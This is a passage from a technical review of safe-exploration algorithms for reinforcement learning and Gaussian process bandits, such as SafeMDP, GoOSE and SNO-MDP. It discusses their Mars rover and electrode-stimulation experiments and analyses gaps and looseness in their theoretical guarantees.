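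The safe set must keep growing until it contains all of $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$. To see why, suppose the agent has not yet certified some state $s$ that it should be able to certify. There is then a state $s'$ in $\hat{S}_t$ with $g(s') - \varepsilon - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$. The upper bound at $s'$ is at least $g(s')$, so $s'$ is an expander, and the agent keeps measuring until every expander's interval is at most $\varepsilon$ wide. At that point $l_t(s') \ge g(s') - \varepsilon$, which is enough to certify $s$. The information-gain argument that limits regret also limits how long the intervals can stay wide.

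The theorem shows that safe exploration finishes, but its bound on the number of measurements is too loose to give a useful estimate of how soon. For a region of 400 cells with $\sigma = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and both $\Gamma$ and the multiplier held at 5, $t^*$ is about 9 million. But 100 readings of one cell would narrow its interval to 0.1, so 40,000 readings would be enough for the whole region. The theorem's number is larger because the proof allows for 400 separate stages of growth and gives each one the worst-case number of readings, as if nothing the agent learned carried over. With the multiplier that Turchetta and colleagues use, taken from the older bound of Srinivas and colleagues, $t^*$ is about 20 trillion for $\delta = 0.05$.

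### The Mars experiment

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a real height map of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars. The simulated rover starts on fairly flat ground near the top centre. The top right corner has a hill it can't climb, and the bottom right has a crater it can't leave. The rover's GP over heights has a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 5/2$, a length-scale of 14.5 metres and a prior standard deviation of 10 metres. Before any readings, the height difference between neighbouring cells has a standard deviation of about 0.89 metres under this model. The threshold is $-0.47$, so the rover can't certify any move as safe from the prior alone.

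Each method ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action. SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area and attempted nothing unsafe. It went round the crater, leaving out some safe ground near the edge that would have needed more data. The four baselines each lacked something:

| Method | What it leaves out | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Most uncertain safe move | Expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
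| No returnability | The check for a way back | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
| No safety threshold | The check on steepness | Crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe action |
| Random exploration | All planning | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

The baseline without expanders took readings wherever uncertainty was highest, including places where a reading could not enlarge the safe set. The baseline without a threshold checked that it could get back, but in this MDP every cell can be reached from every other, so the check excluded nothing. These results are good evidence that SafeMDP needs all of its parts.

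The rover experiment provides much less evidence about the theorem, because it did not use the theorem's settings. The rover certified moves directly from the GP intervals and used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders. Turchetta and colleagues also fixed $\beta_t$ at 2, aiming for safety at each iteration rather than over the whole run. Their interval uses the square root of $\beta_t$, so its lower bound was about 1.41 standard deviations below the mean. Even if the GP were exactly right, the true value at a given state would fall below such a bound about 8 per cent of the time. The 5-degree margin in the threshold gave the rover some protection, and most moves on flat ground are far from the limit.

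The test also covered only one site, and Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the kernel's settings to get both safety and good exploration. A rover on unfamiliar ground could not do that by trial and error, and one reviewer asked how sensitive safety would be to poor settings. Two reviewers also noted that the experiment did not compare SafeMDP with Moldovan and Abbeel's method, even though it used their rover problem. The paper therefore doesn't show how much exploration, if any, SafeMDP gives up in exchange for less computation.

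## When should it stop studying safety and start collecting reward?

SafeMDP maps safe ground but is not designed to collect reward. A rover sent to do science needs to do both, and time spent studying safety delays the reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a delay of ten steps reduces the value of all later reward by about 65 per cent. But a rover that stops studying safety too soon may settle on mediocre ground next to much better ground.

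### Weighing everything at every step

Wachi and colleagues made the first attempt at this problem for an MDP with Gaussian process beliefs. Their algorithm, SafeExpOpt-MDP, has no separate phases. At every step it sorts the states into three classes. Safe states are those that pass SafeMDP's tests, including reachability and returnability. A state is unsafe if $u_t(s') + L\,d(s,s') \le h$ for some state $s'$, because then even the steepest possible rise from $s'$ would not lift it above the threshold. All other states are uncertain, with one exception: ground that passes the safety test but has no certified way back counts as unsafe. (This gives the agent no reason to look for a way out of a crater whose floor it already knows to be safe.)

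The agent then solves two planning problems. The optimistic one treats every uncertain state as safe, and the pessimistic one treats every uncertain state as unsafe. Both use Kolter and Ng's exploration bonus for reward, with a constant of 2.5. Let $J^+(s')$ and $J^-(s')$ be the resulting values of moving to $s'$. The agent moves to the safe neighbour with the highest

$$J^-(s') + \eta\,\left[\,J^+(s') - J^-(s')\,\right],$$

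where the designer picks a weight $\eta$ between 0 and 1. The bracket is large where uncertain ground could add a lot of reward, so the agent ignores uncertain ground that would not change its plans. Moldovan and Abbeel's explorer, by comparison, gives every unvisited state the same bonus.

Suppose the agent is at cell A, which gives a reward of 1 per step. Cell B next to it is safe but gives no reward, and beyond B is an uncertain cell C that gives 3 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no reward bonus, the values are as follows.

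| Next cell | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value | Combined, $\eta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (stay) | 10.0 | 25.3 | 17.65 |
| B | 9.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 |

The agent moves to B, where it can take readings that give it information about C. It would have stayed at A if $\eta$ were below about 0.37.

If readings at B can never settle whether C is safe, the agent could stay at B indefinitely and earn nothing. It has to choose between waiting at B and going back to A, and the values are the same as before, so it waits. More readings don't change this, because the optimistic value depends only on C being uncertain, not on whether the agent can ever certify C as safe.

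Wachi and colleagues tested the algorithm with $\eta = 0.5$ on 100 random 30-by-30 grids and on two Martian sites. The first site was a 40-by-30-metre patch with a small rectangle of scientific interest. The second was a 1.75-kilometre square near Holden Crater, a former candidate landing site for the Mars 2020 rover.

| Agent | Random grids (normalised reward) | First Mars site (reward) | Holden Crater (reward) |
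|---|---|---|---|
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.77 | 36 | 67 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel's method | 0.74 | 29 | 45 |
| SafeMDP | 0.70 | 5 | 0 |
| Safety known in advance | 0.84 | 48 | 78 |
| Safety and reward known in advance | 1.00 | 63 | 458 |

SafeExpOpt-MDP collected the most reward of the three learners in every test and also explored the least ground. On the random grids, its lead over Moldovan and Abbeel's method was small compared with the spread between runs, which was about 0.2 for both. At Holden Crater, the main obstacle was not knowing where the reward was. Telling the rover which cells were safe raised its reward only from 67 to 78, while telling it about reward as well raised it to 458. The ground around the starting point was safe and had no reward, so all directions looked equally good and the rover wandered at random until it found the region of interest.

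Wachi and colleagues proved that the combined value approaches the same weighted combination of the true optimistic and pessimistic values. This doesn't show that the agent's reward approaches the best a safe agent could get. They left finite-time rates to future work.

### Finishing safety first

In the bandit setting, a simpler approach is to finish studying safety before collecting reward. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) introduced StageOpt for problems where payoff and safety are separate functions. In the first stage, the learner repeatedly measures the expander with the widest safety interval, as in SafeMDP but without having to travel to it. When every expander's interval is narrower than an accuracy $\varepsilon$, the learner switches to GP-UCB inside the certified set.

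One reason to separate the stages is that payoff and safety may have different units. SafeOpt picks its next measurement by comparing interval widths, and it makes little sense to compare a width in degrees with a width in newtons. Separate stages also let the experimenter measure safety and payoff at different times. In the first stage, a therapist could ask only whether a stimulation pattern is comfortable, and measure its effectiveness later.

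In simulations on a 25-by-25 grid, StageOpt enlarged the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found a good option sooner, although the two performed about equally in the simplest setting. The safety functions had a tenth of the amplitude of the payoff function, which probably put SafeOpt at a disadvantage because payoff intervals would usually be the widest. The simulations also used a looser stopping rule than the theory, ending the first stage when the safe set had not grown for 10 rounds, or after 80 of the 100 rounds at the latest. A plateau of 10 rounds doesn't prove that the set has stopped growing, because a cell near the threshold may need more than 10 readings before its neighbour can be certified as safe. Stopping too soon reduces the payoff but does not make the learner less safe.

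Sui and colleagues also used StageOpt to choose electrode patterns for a tetraplegic patient practising gripping, over 564 trials in ten weeks. The physicians were confident that the learner had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and it chose no unsafe pattern. After about 400 trials, its patterns gave better results than the physicians' best choice. However, the study had only one patient, and the method assumes that the patient's response doesn't change over time. Some of the late gains could reflect ten weeks of rehabilitation.

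So the learner spent more than half of the trial mapping the safe region. That may be reasonable for a therapy that a patient will use for years, but it is a long time to spend if much of the region could never contain the best option.

### Studying safety only on demand

Even when a bandit learner already knows that the best option is safe, StageOpt measures options all along the boundary of the safe set before using it. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduces GoOSE (goal-oriented safe exploration), which avoids this waste and can be added to any algorithm that seeks reward without regard for safety. The paper calls that algorithm the oracle. For bandits, the oracle can be GP-UCB, and *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) uses this variant in its comparisons.

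The oracle suggests an option. If GoOSE has already certified it as safe, the learner tries it. If not, GoOSE takes safety readings at certified options until it can either certify the suggestion or rule it out. If it rules the suggestion out, the oracle has to suggest another option. GoOSE therefore studies an option's safety only if the oracle has suggested that option or if it lies on the way to one the oracle has suggested.

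To rule options out, GoOSE keeps an optimistic safe set alongside the pessimistic one. Starting from the certified states, it adds every state $s$ for which

$$u_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') - \varepsilon \ge h \quad \text{for some } s' \text{ already in the set},$$

keeps those that are also reachable and returnable, and repeats until nothing changes. The result contains every state that the agent might still be able to certify if the safety function turned out as favourable as the upper bounds allow. The oracle may choose only from this set.

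The $\varepsilon$ in the formula keeps the agent from waiting forever at B. Suppose that B is the only certified cell near C, and that readings have narrowed B's interval to a width of $\varepsilon$ without certifying C. The upper bound at B is then at most $l_t(B) + \varepsilon$, so the left side of the test is at most $l_t(B) - L\,d(B,C)$, which is below $h$ because C has failed the pessimistic test. C therefore leaves the optimistic set, and the oracle has to choose another cell.

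GoOSE uses the suggested state to guide its safety readings. It ranks the uncertain states by a priority that the designer supplies, such as how easily the agent could travel from each one to the suggested state through the optimistic set. Among the uncertain states that a favourable reading at some certified state could certify, it picks those with the highest priority. It then considers the certified states where a reading could certify one of these, and measures the one with the widest interval. If all priorities are equal, this rule reduces to SafeMDP's. GoOSE also certifies faster than SafeMDP from the same data, because it repeats the pessimistic expansion until nothing changes. In a chain of $m$ cells where each lower bound is enough to certify the next cell, SafeMDP needs $m-1$ rounds to certify the chain and GoOSE needs one.

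In bandit simulations, GoOSE reduced regret faster than SafeOpt and StageOpt did. The advantage was larger in two dimensions than in one, because a two-dimensional safe region has a longer boundary where the other methods use up readings. Turchetta and colleagues also simulated a Mars rover that had to find a safe path to a fixed target, on maps from 16 locations with four start-target pairs on each. The table gives typical results (geometric means) as a percentage of SafeMDP's.

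| Measure | GoOSE | SafeExpOpt-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Readings before the first path to the target | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the exploration route | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computation time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

GoOSE needed the fewest readings, but SafeExpOpt-MDP's driving cost was about a twentieth of GoOSE's. If limiting driving matters more than limiting readings, SafeExpOpt-MDP did better in this test, although it cannot guarantee that it will find a path if one exists. Turchetta and colleagues suggest lowering the priority of distant states to reduce GoOSE's travel. Because the rover knew its target from the start, the Mars test shows how efficiently GoOSE studies safety for a given goal but provides little evidence about finding a goal when reward is unknown.

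### SNO-MDP step by step

SNO-MDP applies StageOpt's two phases to an MDP where the reward and safety functions are both unknown. According to Wachi and Sui, separating the phases is useful because once the certified region is fixed, the agent can ignore uncertainty about safety and solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem within that region.

The first phase is SafeMDP with some additions. Write $\hat{S}_t$ for the certified states that the agent may enter, as before, and $\hat{O}_t$ for the corresponding optimistic set. In each round the agent does the following:

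1. It updates $\hat{S}_t$ as SafeMDP does, and $\hat{O}_t$ in the same way from the upper bounds.
2. It takes the shortest certified route to SafeMDP's choice of target, the expander with the widest safety interval, and updates its beliefs about both reward and safety on the way.
3. It runs the early stopping test described below, and goes to the second phase if the test succeeds.
4. Otherwise, it goes to the second phase if every expander's interval is narrower than $\varepsilon_g$, and starts another round if not.

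The agent ignores reward when it chooses a target in this phase. It still observes rewards along the way, so it starts the second phase with a partly informed belief about them. Wachi and Sui use the shortest route in their experiments, but they also suggest a route that favours cells with wide safety intervals, so that the agent would learn more about safety as it travels.

In the second phase the agent computes an optimistic reward for each certified state, $U_t(s) = \mu_t^r(s) + \alpha_{t+1}\sigma_t^r(s)$, and solves

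$$J(s) = \max_{s' \in \hat{S}_{t^*}} \left[\, U_t(s') + \gamma J(s') \,\right],$$

where $t^*$ is the time at which the first phase ended and $s'$ ranges over the states one move away. The beliefs about reward and safety stay fixed during this calculation, so the agent can solve the equation by value iteration, the standard method for known rewards. As in the unconstrained case, it replans after each reading. The one restriction is that it never plans a move out of the certified set.

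### The early stopping test

Without step 3, the agent studies safety until every expander's interval is narrow, however little reward the remaining ground could offer. Wachi and Sui's remedy is a test called ES2, for "early stopping of exploration of safety". The agent imagines that every state in the optimistic set is safe, and gives each state a reward that favours leaving the certified region:

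$$r'(s) = \begin{cases} \mu_t^r(s) - \alpha_t\sigma_t^r(s) & \text{if } s \in \hat{S}_t, \\ \mu_t^r(s) + \alpha_t\sigma_t^r(s) & \text{if } s \in \hat{O}_t \text{ but } s \notin \hat{S}_t. \end{cases}$$

The agent then finds the best policy for this imaginary problem, where rewards inside the certified region are at their lowest plausible values and rewards outside are at their highest. If that policy never leaves the region, the agent stops studying safety.

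Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent is at a certified cell whose reward is at least 0.7. Staying is worth at least $0.7/(1-0.9) = 7$. If the neighbouring uncertain cell has a reward of at most 0.6, leaving is worth at most 6, so the agent has no reason to find out whether that cell is safe. If that cell's reward could be as high as 0.9, leaving could be worth 9, so the agent continues to study safety.

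The comparison depends on distance. If the agent must cross two cells with no reward to reach the outside cell with an upper bound of 0.9, going there is worth $0.9^2 \times 9 \approx 7.3$, which is still more than 7. With three such cells the value falls to about 6.6, and the agent stays. At a discount factor of 0.99, the outside cell would remain attractive across about 25 such cells. An agent with a higher discount factor therefore has to study a larger area before it can stop under ES2.

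The test also applies to every certified state, wherever the agent is. Suppose a certified cell on the border is three moves from the cell worth 0.7, with nothing of value in between. Going back is worth $0.9^2 \times 7 \approx 5.7$, while stepping out to the neighbour with an upper bound of 0.6 could be worth 6. The best policy leaves the region from that border cell, so the test fails even though an agent at the good cell would never go there. Testing only the agent's route from its current position would let it stop studying safety earlier.

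Wachi and Sui's pseudocode does not specify the initial optimistic set. GoOSE starts with all states. If $\hat{O}_t$ started from the safe seed instead, it would grow by at most one move per round, and the test might succeed in an early round because the set did not yet include a high-reward area further away.

### What the agent may do after stopping

Let $\mathcal{Y}_t$ be the set of states that the imaginary policy moves to from the certified states. ES2 succeeds when $\mathcal{Y}_t$ lies inside $\hat{S}_t$. From then on, Wachi and Sui restrict planning to $\mathcal{Y}_t$ instead of the whole certified set, which can keep the agent out of rewarding states it has already certified.

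Consider a corridor of five certified cells, numbered 0 to 4, with nothing attractive outside it. The reward is between 0.7 and 0.8 at cell 2, between 0.1 and 1.5 at cell 4, and close to zero elsewhere. The imaginary policy uses the lower values, so it heads for cell 2 from everywhere. It moves from 0 to 1, from 4 to 3, and from 1, 2 and 3 to cell 2, so $\mathcal{Y}_t$ contains only cells 1, 2 and 3. An agent that planned over the whole corridor with optimistic rewards would inspect cell 4. An agent restricted to $\mathcal{Y}_t$ stays at cell 2 forever, even if the reward at cell 4 is 1.4. Planning over all of $\hat{S}_t$ would remove this problem without reducing safety.

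The pseudocode has a more serious mistake when ES2 never succeeds. This can easily happen, for example if a promising area lies beyond a ravine and the agent can neither certify it nor rule it out. SNO-MDP's optimistic set has no $\varepsilon$ to remove such an area, so the first phase ends only when the expanders' intervals are narrow enough. At that point $\mathcal{Y}_t$ still contains at least one uncertified state, because otherwise the early stopping test would have succeeded. The pseudocode plans over $\mathcal{Y}_t$ anyway, so an agent that followed it literally could drive into uncertified ground. The accompanying text correctly says that an agent without early stopping should plan over the certified set, and an implementation should do the same here.

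### Weighting states by their chance of being safe

ES2 is cautious about stopping because it treats every state in the optimistic set as if the agent were sure to certify it. A cell with a 5 per cent chance of being safe can therefore hold up the second phase as long as one with a 95 per cent chance. Wachi and Sui's practical variant, P-ES2, takes the probability from the safety belief:

$$p(s) = \Pr\left[g(s) \ge h\right] = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^g(s) - h}{\sigma^g(s)}\right),$$

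where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. In the imaginary problem, a move to $s$ now succeeds with probability $p(s)$ and otherwise sends the agent to a fictitious state where it earns nothing forever. The value equation becomes

$$V(s) = \max_{s'}\; p(s')\left[\, r'(s') + \gamma V(s') \,\right],$$

and the agent stops when the best policy for this problem stays inside the certified set. The risk is only part of the calculation, and the agent still enters certified states only.

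The equation applies the probability again on every step, including steps on which the agent stays where it is. But whether a cell is safe is a fixed fact, and an agent that has survived one step there would survive the next. Suppose that the outside cell has an upper reward of 0.9 and an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If the risk counted once, leaving would be worth $0.8 \times 9 = 7.2$, slightly more than staying at the cell worth 7. In P-ES2 it is worth only

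$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.8} \approx 2.6,$$

so the agent stops. If we treat the certified cell as completely safe, the outside cell would need a probability above about 97 per cent to keep exploration going.

P-ES2 also reduces the value of certified cells. After the two readings in the earlier corridor example, the agent had certified cell 2 through the Lipschitz limit, but its safety estimate for that cell was 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.34, so P-ES2 gives the cell an 84 per cent chance of being safe. As a result, the agent strongly prefers places where the safety estimate is well above the threshold, and it usually stops studying safety earlier. This variant has no guarantee of near-optimal reward, and Wachi and Sui justify it by its performance.

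### The synthetic grid

Wachi and Sui first tested SNO-MDP on a 20-by-20 grid with randomly generated reward and safety, in a simulator they released as GP-Safety-Gym. The agent could observe both functions at its own cell and at the neighbouring cells, which makes the task considerably easier. In the corridor, for instance, the agent could measure cell 1 directly and learn whether it was safe before moving. This setup suits a rover with a short-range camera, but the test doesn't show how well the algorithm would do if the agent had to enter a cell to measure it.

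With a discount factor of 0.99, SNO-MDP with ES2 switched to the second phase and then reached the same reward as an agent that knew the reward and safety functions. SafeMDP earned less because it does not seek reward. SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it had not expanded the safe region far enough. P-ES2 reached high reward sooner than ES2 did. None of the agents took an unsafe action.

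### The Mars results

The second test used the same 40-by-30 patch of Mars as the first site in the SafeExpOpt-MDP experiments. Slopes steeper than 25 degrees were unsafe, and Wachi and Sui added a smooth random reward. The scores are total reward over the episode, relative to an agent that knew the reward and safety functions from the start.

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and reward known | 1.00 | 0 |
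| SNO-MDP with P-ES2 | 0.81 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP with ES2 | 0.78 | 0 |
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 | 0 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 | 0 |

SNO-MDP's lead comes from early stopping (ES2), which raised its score from 0.49 to 0.78. Without ES2, it spent so much of the episode mapping safe ground that it scored less than SafeExpOpt-MDP, the method it was meant to improve on. The gain depends on the length of the episode, since a longer one would leave more time to benefit from a complete map. It also depends on the discount factor, which was 0.9 here. At that value, reward from distant ground counts for little, so ES2 can stop exploration sooner than it could at 0.99.

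The 0.03 difference between P-ES2 and ES2 is too small to rank them, since the scores come from one patch of terrain and Wachi and Sui report no spread across runs. They also did not compare against GoOSE, although they took the idea of an optimistic safe set partly from it. That comparison would have been informative because GoOSE also avoids studying irrelevant ground, and does so from the first round, whereas SNO-MDP ignores reward when choosing its targets until ES2 succeeds.

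The Mars test doesn't show which method is safest, because none of them violated the safety constraint. It also doesn't test the theoretical intervals, because Wachi and Sui set the multipliers by hand. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) reran SNO-MDP with ES2 in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* and needed different settings to reproduce its original results. In their rerun, it violated the safety constraint once on Martian terrain.

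## What does the safety constraint cost in reward and in samples?

In the Mars test, SNO-MDP with early stopping earned 78 per cent of the reward of an agent that knew both functions from the start. Wachi and Sui also give three theorems meant to limit the loss on any terrain that meets their assumptions. The guarantees are much weaker than the experimental result, and parts of the proofs don't hold as written. Results for bandits, where the learner doesn't have to travel, show more clearly which losses are unavoidable.

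### SNO-MDP's three theorems

The first theorem extends SafeMDP's guarantee so that it counts moves instead of readings. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every state the agent visits is safe, and within $t^*$ steps the agent has certified all of $\bar{R}_{\varepsilon_g}(S_0)$, the region it could hope to certify at accuracy $\varepsilon_g$. Here $t^*$ is the smallest integer for which

$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\,\Gamma_{t^*}} \ge \frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})}\cdot\frac{|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|\,D}{\varepsilon_g^2}.$$

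The new factor is the diameter $D$, the number of steps between the two states that are furthest apart. It appears because the agent may have to cross the map for every reading.

The second theorem is about reward when the agent does not stop early. Let $V^*$ be the best value available to an agent that knows the reward function and stays inside $\bar{R}_{\varepsilon_g}(S_0)$. Let $R_{\max}$ be the largest possible reward, and let $V_{\max} = R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Then, with high probability, on all but $t^*$ steps,

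$$V^{\pi_t}(s_t) \ge V^*(s_t) - V_{\max}\left(\delta + \frac{\Sigma_{t^*}}{R_{\max}}\right), \qquad \Sigma_t = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{8\,\alpha_t\,\Gamma^r_t}{t\,\ln(1+\sigma_r^{-2})}},$$

where $\Gamma^r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the information gain and noise level for reward. The third theorem makes the same promise for SNO-MDP with the early stopping test ES2, with the step $\tilde{t}$ at which the test succeeds in place of $t^*$.

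Guarantees of this form come from PAC-MDP analysis (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which counts the agent's mistakes. A step is a mistake if, from the agent's current state, its policy is worth less than the optimum by more than the tolerance. The theorem limits the number of mistakes but not their size, so the agent may earn almost nothing during the first $t^*$ steps. Regret, by contrast, is the sum of all losses.

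### How the proof works

The proof of the second theorem compares three values at the agent's current state: the value $J$ that the agent calculates from its optimistic rewards, the optimum $V^*$, and the value $V^{\pi_t}$ that its policy will earn.

The proof first shows that $J$ is at least $V^*$. By step $t^*$ the certified set contains $\bar{R}_{\varepsilon_g}(S_0)$, so the agent can choose any move that the optimal policy can. If the error bars contain the true rewards, the agent's optimistic rewards are at least as high. Let $m$ be the smallest value of $J - V^*$ at any state in the region. The Bellman equation then gives $m \ge \gamma m$, so $m$ cannot be negative.

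Next, the proof bounds how far $J$ can exceed $V^{\pi_t}$. On each future step, the optimistic reward exceeds the true reward by at most twice the bonus, though Wachi and Sui count the bonus only once. With discounting, a constant error per step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times that error, which gives the $\Sigma_{t^*}$ term.

The term $V_{\max}\,\delta$ accounts for the possibility that the agent leaves the certified region. It relies on an older lemma that if two decision problems agree on a set of states, a policy's values in the two problems differ by at most $V_{\max}$ times the probability of leaving that set.

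### A loss that more data cannot remove

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, $V_{\max}$ is 100. A failure probability of 0.05 therefore permits a loss of 5, however much data the agent collects.

This loss seems to come from the proof, not the algorithm. The planner never selects a move out of the certified set, and moves are deterministic, so the probability of leaving the set is zero. The 5 per cent is the chance that the error bars are wrong, a case that a high-probability theorem already excludes. The term would make sense in a bound on expected loss, because an agent with wrong error bars might lose everything.

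A designer who keeps the term can also make it small without raising the multiplier much, since $\delta$ affects the multiplier only through a logarithm. Reducing $\delta$ from 0.05 to 0.0005 lowers the permitted loss from 5 to 0.05 and, in the earlier example with $\Gamma = 5$, raises Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier from 5.2 to 6.2.

### An average in place of a maximum

The reward term has a more serious problem. The proof needs the bonus to be small at every certified state, and Wachi and Sui cite a lemma by Chowdhury and Gopalan for this. That lemma is about a sum over the states the agent has visited. Losalka and Scarlett (2022), in *Benefits of Monotonicity in Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, state it as

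$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sigma_{t-1}(s_t) \le \sqrt{4(T+2)\,\Gamma_T}.$$

Dividing by $T$ shows that the average standard deviation is small. But the average covers only visited states, so it does not bound the uncertainty at a certified state the agent has never visited.

Such states could easily occur in the Mars simulation. Under Wachi and Sui's kernels, the terrain heights at two points six metres apart have a correlation of 0.88, while the rewards there have a correlation of only 0.01. A safety reading can therefore help certify ground as safe while its reward remains almost completely unknown. During the first phase, the agent picks its targets by safety uncertainty alone, so it does not seek out such ground.

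The usual PAC-MDP argument suggests a repair. If the agent's plan leads to a state with a large bonus, the agent will learn a lot when it gets there, and it can't do this indefinitely. By the sum of variances used in the regret proof for GP-UCB, at most

$$\frac{2\,\Gamma^r_T}{\eta^2\,\ln(1+1/\lambda)}$$

visits can be to states where the standard deviation is $\eta$ or more. A corrected theorem would have to allow for mistakes on the way to these states as well as in the first phase. The bound on mistakes would then depend on how hard the reward function is to learn, as one would expect.

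### Why early stopping can lose reward for good

The proof of the third theorem has another gap because it assumes that the true optimal policy stays within the states SNO-MDP restricts its planning to after ES2 succeeds. This assumption can be false, as in the earlier five-cell corridor example, where the best certified cell lies outside those states.

Planning over the whole certified set fixes that example but not others. Suppose certified cells A and B each have a reward of at least 0.7 and are separated by a single uncertain cell with almost no reward. The only certified route from A to B passes through ten other cells with almost no reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving either A or B does not increase the imaginary policy's return, so ES2 succeeds.

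Now let the true rewards be 0.7 at A and 1.4 at B. If the uncertain cell is safe, going from A to B through it is worth $0.9 \times 14 = 12.6$. The long route is worth only $0.9^{10} \times 14 \approx 4.9$, less than the 7 an agent earns by staying at A, so the agent stays there even if it knows B's true reward. ES2 checks whether an uncertain cell could be a better destination, but it can miss a cell that is useful as a shortcut.

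Even where the third theorem holds, its bound is weakest when early stopping saves the most steps. Suppose that ES2 succeeds after 200 steps, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, a norm bound of 1, $\delta = 0.05$ for both functions and a discount factor of 0.99. The information gain is then at least 5, because 200 readings at a single cell would give that much, and the theorem's bound on the loss is at least 17 out of 100. If ES2 succeeds after 20 steps, the bound is at least 39. The agent keeps learning about reward after stopping, but the bound does not shrink because the theorem fixes $\Sigma$ at the moment of stopping.

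### Millions of steps to map a small grid

On the 20-by-20 grid from Wachi and Sui's synthetic test, opposite corners are 38 steps apart. If all 400 cells are safe, $\varepsilon_g = 0.1$ and the noise standard deviation is 0.1, the first theorem requires the ratio $t^*/(\beta_{t^*}\Gamma_{t^*})$ to reach about 2.6 million.

Both $\beta$ and $\Gamma$ grow with $t$, so $t^*$ is larger still. By the time the condition holds, readings at a single cell would give an information gain of about 11. With $B = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this makes $t^*$ at least 45 million, which would take a rover 86 years at one step a minute. If the multiplier applies directly to the standard deviation, as the cited confidence bound requires, $\beta^2$ replaces $\beta$ and $t^*$ rises to at least 72 million. Because SNO-MDP computes its posterior with the actual noise variance, the multiplier should also follow the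 formula by Whitehouse and colleagues, which gives about 6.6 here instead of 1.6 and raises $t^*$ to about 1.5 billion.

The diameter can also be too small if it is measured across open ground. On a grid where the safe cells form a winding corridor, two cells can be more than 200 steps apart because the agent has to stay in the corridor. The theorem should use the distance along this safe route.

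As with SafeMDP's bound, most of the 45 million steps come from the method of proof. Losalka and Scarlett point out that a "fairly trivial" algorithm has a better guarantee than SafeOpt. It measures every certified option until it knows the value to within half the tolerance, expands the certified set with the Lipschitz constant, and repeats. On this grid, 78 readings per cell, or about 31,000 in all, are enough for all 400 estimates to be within 0.05 with probability 95 per cent. Travelling up to 38 steps to each cell adds 15,000 moves, which brings the total to about 46,000 steps, or 32 days at one a minute. That is about a thousandth of the 45 million steps, even though the algorithm uses no information from the kernel about neighbouring cells except the Lipschitz limit.

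Even 46,000 steps is a long time for an agent that discounts future reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, all the reward after step 1,000 accounts for about 0.004 per cent of the largest possible total. A guarantee that begins at $t^*$ therefore describes only how well the agent will behave later, and has almost no bearing on the value of the whole run measured from the start.

### Regret with a safe first phase

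The bandit setting has no travel or discounting, so the effect of the safety constraint is easier to isolate. In *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2020) introduced the SGP-UCB algorithm and gave what they describe as the first sublinear regret bounds for this problem. They assume that the reward and safety functions are draws from known GPs.

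For the first $T'$ rounds, SGP-UCB picks options at random from the safe seed. After that, it follows GP-UCB, restricted to options whose lower safety bound reaches the threshold. It uses no Lipschitz constant and does not search for expanders. It relies on the seed readings alone to provide enough information about the safety function to certify the best option as safe.

How long this takes depends on how safe the best option is. Suppose that its safety value is at least $h + \varepsilon$. Its lower bound is at least its true value minus $2\beta\sigma_{t-1}$, so the learner certifies it once

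$$\sigma_{t-1}^2 \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta^2}.$$

If the kernel corresponds to finitely many features, random seed readings reduce the variance everywhere roughly as $2\sigma^2/(\kappa T')$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. The number $\kappa$ measures how well the seed covers all directions in the space of features, and it is zero if some direction is missing. Combining the two conditions gives

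$$T' = \frac{8\,\sigma^2\beta_T^2}{\kappa\,\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \mathrm{Reg}(T) \le W\,T' + \alpha_T\sqrt{\frac{8\,T\,\Gamma_T}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})}},$$

where $W$ bounds the difference in reward between any two options. (A separate minimum on $T'$ matters only when $\varepsilon$ is large.) The second term is the ordinary GP-UCB bound, so the first term is the price of safety. For a fixed margin $\varepsilon$ it grows only logarithmically with $T$, but halving the margin quadruples it.

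If the best option lies exactly on the safety boundary, no finite first phase is certain to certify it. The learner can instead aim for the best option that is safe by a margin of $\varepsilon$. If the reward lost is proportional to the margin, the total loss, apart from the ordinary regret, is of order $\varepsilon T + 1/\varepsilon^2$. The best choice of $\varepsilon$ is about $T^{-1/3}$, which gives a loss of order $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{T}$.

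Amani and colleagues compared the algorithms on sets of 100 random options in two dimensions, over 500 rounds and 30 repetitions. With a large seed, SGP-UCB had lower regret than StageOpt and a version of SafeOpt for separate safety functions, because neither could reach the best option through the Lipschitz rule. With a medium-sized seed, StageOpt did well by comparison, and with a small seed, SGP-UCB did poorly. The regret of a version with no first phase grew almost linearly in every case.

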